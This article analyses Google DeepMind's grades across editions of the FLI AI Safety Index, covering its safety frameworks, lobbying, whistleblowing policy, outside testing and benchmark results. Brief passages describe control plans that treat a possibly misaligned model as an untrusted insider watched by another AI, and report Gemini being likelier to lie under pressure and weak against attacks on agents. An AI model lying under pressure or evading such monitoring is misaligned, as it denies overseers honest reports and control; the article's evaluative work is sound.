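SaferAI gave Google DeepMind 90% for describing its danger thresholds in words, but 10% for putting numbers on them. It also gave the company 10% for its commitment to pause development when protections fall short, compared with 90% for Meta. Google DeepMind had chosen a security level for each critical capability level related to misuse, but it had not specified the measures needed to reach that security level and scored zero for this.

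Reviewers saw these percentages with the supporting quotations and applied their own weights to decide the grades. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all received 1.5, although SaferAI had scored them differently. The panel praised Google DeepMind's alert thresholds, which flag a model before it reaches a CCL, but criticised all the frameworks for covering too few risks and lacking outside enforcement.

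The revision probably explains some of the rise from 0.80, but FLI had also changed its grading scale. A company no longer needed an external mechanism to encourage compliance to earn a C; its framework only had to prevent catastrophe "with a moderate degree of confidence".

### Existential Safety: D-

In December the panel had complained that blog posts by researchers were no substitute for a company strategy. On April 2, 2025, Google DeepMind released *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a paper of about 80,000 words. Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* (2025) presented it as a call to plan for long-term safety while competition pushed the industry to move faster. The company's score in this domain nevertheless fell from 1.10 to 0.77.

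The paper defines AGI as AI that performs roughly as well as the top 1% of skilled adults, and says such systems might plausibly arrive before 2030. It identifies four kinds of risk: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. It concentrates on the first two.

To prevent misuse, they proposed testing models for dangerous abilities, restricting access to those abilities, and then having testers try to break through the restrictions. Against misalignment, where an AI pursues goals its developers did not intend, they proposed two lines of defence. First, developers train the model to behave well with the help of amplified oversight, one of the safety team's three bets from 2024. Second, in case the training fails, developers treat the model as an untrusted insider, limiting its access and having another AI watch its actions and pass doubtful ones to a person.

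FLI summarised the paper at length for the panel. One reviewer described Google DeepMind's safety documentation as "well thought out, with a serious commitment to monitoring", but objected that it gave no solid basis for judging the risks acceptably low. The researchers had called their own work "a roadmap rather than a solution" and had excluded superintelligence and AI that rapidly improves itself from its scope.

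That exclusion probably lowered the company's score a lot. In this domain, FLI grades how well a company's strategy would prevent catastrophe from superintelligent AI, and even a D requires one that "may prevent" it. A plan for human-level AI could hardly do well on that scale, however good it was. OpenAI's score also fell, from 0.93 to 0.67, and no company got higher than a D.

The grade gives little sign of how Google DeepMind compared with its competitors. The company had published 28 papers on extreme risks since 2023, compared with 32 from Anthropic and 12 from OpenAI. It was the only company for which FLI found even an "early sketch" of a plan to monitor and control misaligned models used inside the company. FLI found no such safeguards in operation at any company.

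Some critics outside the panel doubted the paper's premise. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research nonprofit, said AGI was too loosely defined to be "rigorously evaluated scientifically" (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

### Governance & Accountability: D

Google DeepMind's score fell from 1.68 to 1.0, its largest drop in any domain. Reviewers marked it down for lobbying, and the evidence went beyond SB 1047. DeepMind had pressed EU institutions not to classify general-purpose AI as high-risk, and Google argued that the rules should apply to companies further down the supply chain. Trade groups with ties to the company opposed New York's RAISE Act, another AI safety bill. Google also supported a federal law that would override state rules on AI.

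Alphabet's general code of conduct covered whistleblowing by Google DeepMind employees, and only fragments of the company's policy were public. FLI compared each company's policy with international standards and gave Google DeepMind 1.54 out of 10, the lowest of the five companies that scored anything. It scored fairly well on reporting channels but got almost nothing for protecting people who report AI safety problems.

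Reviewers also raised past cases of alleged retaliation. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's ethical AI team, left in 2020 and 2021 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of language models. Google fired Satrajit Chatterjee in 2022 after he challenged its research on chip design. Google says Gebru resigned and Mitchell broke security rules, and it called Chatterjee's allegations academic disputes. These cases are weaker evidence about Google DeepMind than the missing policy, because all three people worked for Google rather than DeepMind and FLI's guidance gave older cases less weight.

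### Information Sharing: B

The B is the hardest of the six grades to explain. Three of the domain's six indicators were whether a company had published its system prompts, published a detailed specification of its models' behaviour, and returned FLI's survey. FLI found that Google DeepMind had done none of these.

However, Google had filed a substantial report with the G7 process and published a study of how criminals and state-backed groups tried to misuse Gemini. Google DeepMind's leaders spoke regularly about extreme risks, although Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that "the biggest risk could be missing out". OpenAI received the same 3.0, but it had published a specification of about 28,000 words and seven reports on misuse, and had completed the survey. The reviewers' comments do not explain the tie, and a B for "strong transparency" looks generous to Google DeepMind.

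### Four recommendations

The report included four suggestions for how Google DeepMind could raise its grades "with relatively modest effort":

- Publish its full whistleblowing policy, as OpenAI had done.
- Publish test results for models without safety guardrails.
- Improve coordination between DeepMind's safety team and Google's policy team.
- Invest more in outside tests for dangerous capabilities, and be more open about them.

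The first recommendation is the easiest to follow, since the company only had to release a document. The second might require new tests if the company had never run them on such models. FLI did not elaborate on the third, but its evidence suggests the reason. Shane Legg had told Axios that AI "can and should be regulated", while Google was lobbying against several attempts to regulate it. Better coordination would help only if it changed Google's lobbying, and the safety team may not have the power to do that. FLI also urged every company to publish a first concrete plan for controlling the AGI it hoped to build.

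### The company's objection

FLI focused on Google DeepMind, but The Guardian's *AI firms 'unprepared' for dangers of building human-level systems, report warns* (2025) and City AM's *AI giants 'fundamentally unprepared' for dangers of human level intelligence* both led with the low grades for Existential Safety across the industry. In the press release, Stuart Russell said that some companies were "making token efforts, but none are doing enough", and Max Tegmark called for binding safety standards like those for medicine and aircraft.

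Google DeepMind, which had not commented in December 2024, told The Guardian that its safety work went well beyond what the index had captured.

This has some merit. FLI conceded that companies control what they disclose, which makes it "difficult to distinguish between poor transparency and poor implementation". It could not assess how well companies protected their model weights, for example, because they rarely publish that information. Similarly, Google DeepMind did not mention giving Gemini extra tools during testing in the model card, but said in its framework that it tries to do this when testing models. The panel may have marked the company down for lacking a practice that it followed but had not described.

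But the company had passed up a chance to fill these gaps. On May 28, FLI sent it 34 questions, most of them multiple-choice, and allowed nearly three weeks for answers. Companies could skip any question. The survey covered whistleblowing, outside testing, internal use of models, and safety practices and teams, including some of Google DeepMind's weakest areas. FLI planned to publish the answers, so the company could not have shared confidential work, but it could have described its policies in general terms.

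xAI's result suggests that answering would have helped. It had not published a whistleblowing policy either, but it answered the survey and scored 2.32 for the quality of its policy, ahead of Google DeepMind's 1.54. Anthropic, on the other hand, ignored the survey and still came first, because it had already published more.

The objection also applies to some grades more than others. Unpublished safety work could not change Gemini's benchmark results or Google's lobbying record, but it might have raised the grades for Risk Assessment and whistleblowing, where FLI had treated missing information much as it treated missing safeguards.

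## The C of December 2025, and the same grade in July 2026

Google DeepMind's score rose from 1.76 to 2.08 in the third edition. The company stayed third, behind Anthropic (2.67) and OpenAI (2.31) and far ahead of xAI (1.17). FLI stopped collecting evidence on November 8, 2025, shortly before Google released Gemini 3 Pro, so the panel graded the same flagship model as in July 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

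The full December report by the Future of Life Institute gives exact domain scores, so it is possible to set Google DeepMind's gains beside OpenAI's:

| Domain | Google DeepMind, July 2025 | Google DeepMind, December 2025 | Change | OpenAI's change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 1.8 | 2.68 | +0.88 | +0.80 |
| Current Harms | 2.5 | 2.10 | -0.40 | -1.23 |
| Safety Frameworks | 1.5 | 2.45 | +0.95 | +0.55 |
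| Existential Safety | 0.77 | 1.15 | +0.38 | +0.33 |
| Governance & Accountability | 1.0 | 1.80 | +0.80 | +0.84 |
| Information Sharing | 3.0 | 2.28 | -0.72 | 0 |
| **Overall** | **1.76** | **2.08** | **+0.32** | **+0.21** |

### Gains that OpenAI shared

Google DeepMind and OpenAI improved in the same four domains, and by similar amounts in three of them. Both may have got better at the same time, but FLI had also rewritten its grading scales. In July, a C for Safety Frameworks required a framework that would prevent catastrophe with moderate confidence. In December, a C described a "basic framework" that "lacks clear thresholds or governance detail", which is much easier to achieve. The scale for Existential Safety became easier in a similar way.

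OpenAI had not changed its safety framework since April 2025, but the panel scored it 0.55 higher in December than in July. If the new scale and the two new reviewers raised Google DeepMind's score by the same amount, about 0.4 of its 0.95 gain came from improvements to its own framework. This is only a rough estimate. The new scale did not help every company. xAI's score stayed at 1.5 and Meta's rose by only 0.12, although both had published new versions of their frameworks.

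### What the company told FLI

Google DeepMind completed FLI's survey for the first time, which had its largest effect on whistleblowing. FLI raised its score for the company's whistleblowing policy from 1.54 to 4.9 out of 10, the highest of the eight companies, ahead of OpenAI (4.8) and Anthropic (4.7).

FLI scores each policy on 29 points and gives zero where it has no information. Google got full marks for covering people beyond its current staff, letting them report anonymously and go to outside authorities, and having a separate channel for complaints about executives. It also got full marks for protecting people who report breaches of its safety framework. It scored 2 for keeping reporters' identities confidential. It got zero for an appeals process, for watching for retaliation after a case closes, and for all five items on checking that the system works.

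These scores cannot distinguish a new rule from an old one that Google had only just described. The policy itself was still private, although publishing it had been FLI's first recommendation in July, and the company gave no reason for keeping it so. FLI also concedes that it has to take companies' statements on trust. The rise in the Governance grade is therefore better evidence of openness towards FLI than of stronger protection for employees. (The domain had also lost its lobbying indicator, which probably helped.)

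FLI added one new case to Google's record on retaliation. A former Google Cloud director sued in November 2025, alleging that his supervisor had blacklisted him after he reported the supervisor's misconduct. Google had not responded to a request for comment. The complaint did not concern AI safety, so it is weak evidence of how Google DeepMind would treat someone who raised a safety problem.

The evidence on outside testing was also fuller. Google DeepMind said it chose civil society groups and businesses for their expertise, and had them test for cyberattacks, autonomous systems, societal risks and CBRN weapons. At least one group had three to five weeks of continuous access. The testers could choose their own methods and use Gemini with its safety filters off, and Google did not log their work unless they agreed to share it. But the testers had no access to a "helpful-only" version of Gemini,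 while OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai all said they had given outsiders such versions of their own models.

FLI recommended that Google DeepMind stop using evaluators who were "selectively chosen and compensated". The company's control over the evaluations is a bigger problem than payment, which is a weak objection on its own because companies also pay their financial auditors and few experts can work for weeks unpaid. Google DeepMind picked the testers and did not name them, and its own staff then rated the severity of the findings and wrote the reports. Z.ai, by contrast, let its evaluators publish without its approval once a model was out.

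### Tests of weak validity

The panel also questioned whether Google DeepMind's own tests measured the intended dangers. For CBRN weapons, the company used multiple-choice questions on biology and chemistry and open-ended questions from experts. For AI research, it used five tasks from RE-Bench and left out two others because of security concerns about internet access. A model that answers laboratory questions well might still be of little use to someone in a real laboratory. FLI wanted tests in "more realistic noisy or adversarial conditions".

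This criticism applied to all eight companies, none of which had run an uplift trial on its flagship model. Reviewers also wanted more work on drawing out knowledge that a model has but does not readily show.

Google DeepMind's Risk Assessment score still rose by 0.88, although its model was the same as in July. The panel now had testing details that the July model card had left out. Gemini had tools and 10 to 50 attempts at each challenge in the hacking tests, and 50 attempts in the deception tests. This supports the company's complaint in July that the index had missed some of its safety work. However, the company had still not provided the results from models without guardrails that FLI requested in July.

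### The September 2025 safety framework

Google DeepMind published version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework (FSF) on September 22, 2025. It made three main additions:

- **Harmful manipulation** became a new area of misuse risk, with an exploratory Critical Capability Level (CCL).
- **Misalignment** now covered more than deception, though the company still called its approach exploratory.
- **Internal use** came under the safety rules when Google deploys a model on a large scale inside the company.

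The last of these closes a gap, because a company's staff usually work with a new model before the public does, and rules that apply only at release can come too late. The framework also included a commitment to share information with governments when a model reaches a CCL.

The FSF had already affected how the company handled Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model crossed an alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks but did not reach the CCL. Google DeepMind responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on protections, as the early warning system is designed to prompt. This response is stronger evidence that the company follows the FSF than a written commitment alone.

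Reviewers praised the alert thresholds and the wider coverage, but two weaknesses from July remained. The CCLs were not measurable, and the security levels came without specific measures. Google DeepMind said it left the measures out because it expected them "to evolve substantially". That is a fair reason not to fix every technical detail years ahead, but it does not explain why the company could not publish the measures it uses now.

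FLI also wanted the cyber CCLs to reflect "volume-based risk", presumably because a threshold built around high-impact attacks could miss a model that helps criminals carry out thousands of small ones.

The third gap was in governance. Three councils could review the company's response to an alert: its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. Reviewers could not tell what expertise each had, how they reached decisions, or whether any could stop a release against executives' wishes. FLI had to take its description of the councils from the previous version of the FSF, which suggests that the new version covered them in less detail.

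In July, SaferAI gave Google DeepMind's framework a lower percentage score than Meta's. For December, FLI kept SaferAI's criteria but had its own reviewers do all the scoring, and they rated Google DeepMind (2.45) well above Meta (1.62). SaferAI scores a document point by point, while FLI's reviewers judge the framework as a whole. Both companies had also revised their frameworks since July, so the change in order may partly reflect the new texts.

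### Psychological harm and Character.AI

Google DeepMind's Current Harms grade fell from C+ to C. Gemini's scores on the two Stanford benchmarks were the same as in July, but FLI had replaced two other tests with a set from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS). Lower scores are better on the CAIS tests, and Gemini averaged 67.8, compared with 51.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 38.8 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Only Alibaba's model did worse. Gemini was the worst of the eight models at resisting attacks on AI agents and was more than twice as likely as GPT-5 to lie under pressure.

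Google DeepMind overtook OpenAI in the domain, by 2.10 to 1.77, even though GPT-5 had beaten Gemini on three of the four benchmarks, so reviewers must have given a lot of weight to other evidence. Reviewers again praised Google's SynthID watermarks, although one objected that ordinary users could not check for them. OpenAI faced criticism for how it treated people who said its chatbot had harmed them or their families.

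FLI urged Google DeepMind to do more to prevent psychological harm and to "consider distancing itself from CharacterAI". Character.AI is a start-up whose chatbots play characters, and families have sued it over harm to children. Google licensed its technology and rehired its founders in 2024. Google says the two companies are separate. The licensing deal makes the connection reasonable to consider in a safety index, but it is weak evidence about Gemini, a different product.

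None of the seven indicators in this domain covered psychological harm, so reviewers who counted it relied on their own knowledge. Outsiders cannot tell how much psychological harm affected the grade.

### Lobbying and the Superintelligence Statement

In Information Sharing, reviewers found Google's public position inconsistent. Its leaders spoke about extreme risks and the company had signed the EU's code of practice, but in the United States it had opposed or lobbied against SB 53, the successor to SB 1047. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53.

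A more awkward indicator in this domain recorded whether a company had endorsed the Superintelligence Statement, a call for a ban that FLI had issued only weeks earlier. FLI was therefore grading companies partly on whether they supported its own campaign. The indicator also fits poorly in a domain about openness, because a company can be completely transparent about its plans and still reject a ban on carrying them out.

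The effect on the grade was probably small. The domain had ten indicators, so with equal weights each would make up a tenth of the domain score and a sixtieth of the overall score. Moving from an F to an A on this one would add 0.4 to Google DeepMind's domain score and raise its overall score from 2.08 to about 2.15, which is still a C and third place. Reviewers set their own weights, so some may have given this indicator more weight. But Z.ai, whose leadership had endorsed the statement, scored only 1.92 in the domain, below Google DeepMind's 2.28. The objection is a good reason to remove the indicator, but the indicator does not explain the company's C.

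### July 2026: the same letter, a slightly lower score

In July 2026 Google DeepMind scored 2.01 and kept its C. FLI had collected evidence until June 3, and the company had again completed the survey. The July edition was still the latest on FLI's website in mid-November 2026.

| Domain | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | C+ | C+ |
| Current Harms | C | C |
| Safety Frameworks | C+ | C |
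| Existential Safety | D | D |
| Governance & Accountability | C- | C- |
| Information Sharing | C | B- |

The decline was larger than the letter grades show. Information Sharing rose by at least 0.4, so the other five domains must have fallen by about 0.8 in total to bring the overall score down. Three of them kept the same letters and could have fallen only slightly without losing them. Most of the loss must therefore have come from Safety Frameworks and Risk Assessment, the two domains that had risen most in December. Robert Trager of Oxford also joined the panel, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman left, which could account for some of the difference.

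The Future of Life Institute credited Google DeepMind for its strong watermarking and for the three additions made to its Frontier Safety Framework (FSF) in September 2025. The December panel had already seen those additions.

FLI's main criticism, a new one, was that Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached a red line, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. Google DeepMind had introduced such a condition in February 2025. Reviewers thought these changes had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

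Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has said he would support a pause in frontier AI development. According to FLI, however, every such offer from the leading companies depends on several rivals and countries stopping together, under terms nobody has defined.

FLI again questioned who inside the company could halt a deployment without executives' agreement. It recommended an executive risk officer, independent audits and clear decision-making authority. It also repeated its call for measurable thresholds and for lobbying that matched what the company's leaders said about safety.

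The Current Harms domain had two new indicators, covering serious incidents and military use. Reviewers criticised Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for gradually abandoning earlier bans on military work and seeking defence partnerships. Google DeepMind's grade for Current Harms stayed at C.

### Reactions to both editions

Google DeepMind was not the focus of the December coverage. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) led with the poor grades of Meta, DeepSeek and xAI. The Independent reported that most AI companies were failing to manage catastrophic risks and mentioned Google DeepMind as one of the three highest scorers. Stuart Russell, a panel member, asked companies to show that they could cut the yearly risk of losing control of AI to one in a hundred million, a standard he compared to that for nuclear reactors.

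In July 2026, coverage focused on companies' weaker safety promises. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) suggested that the industry's voluntary safety system was eroding before governments had replaced it with anything durable. Russell said that companies were now planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". His fellow reviewer David Krueger welcomed the chief executives' talk of a coordinated pause but called the lack of credible safety plans "scandalous". eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warned its business readers that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model performs in use. None of the headlines that FLI lists on its page for this edition names Google or DeepMind.
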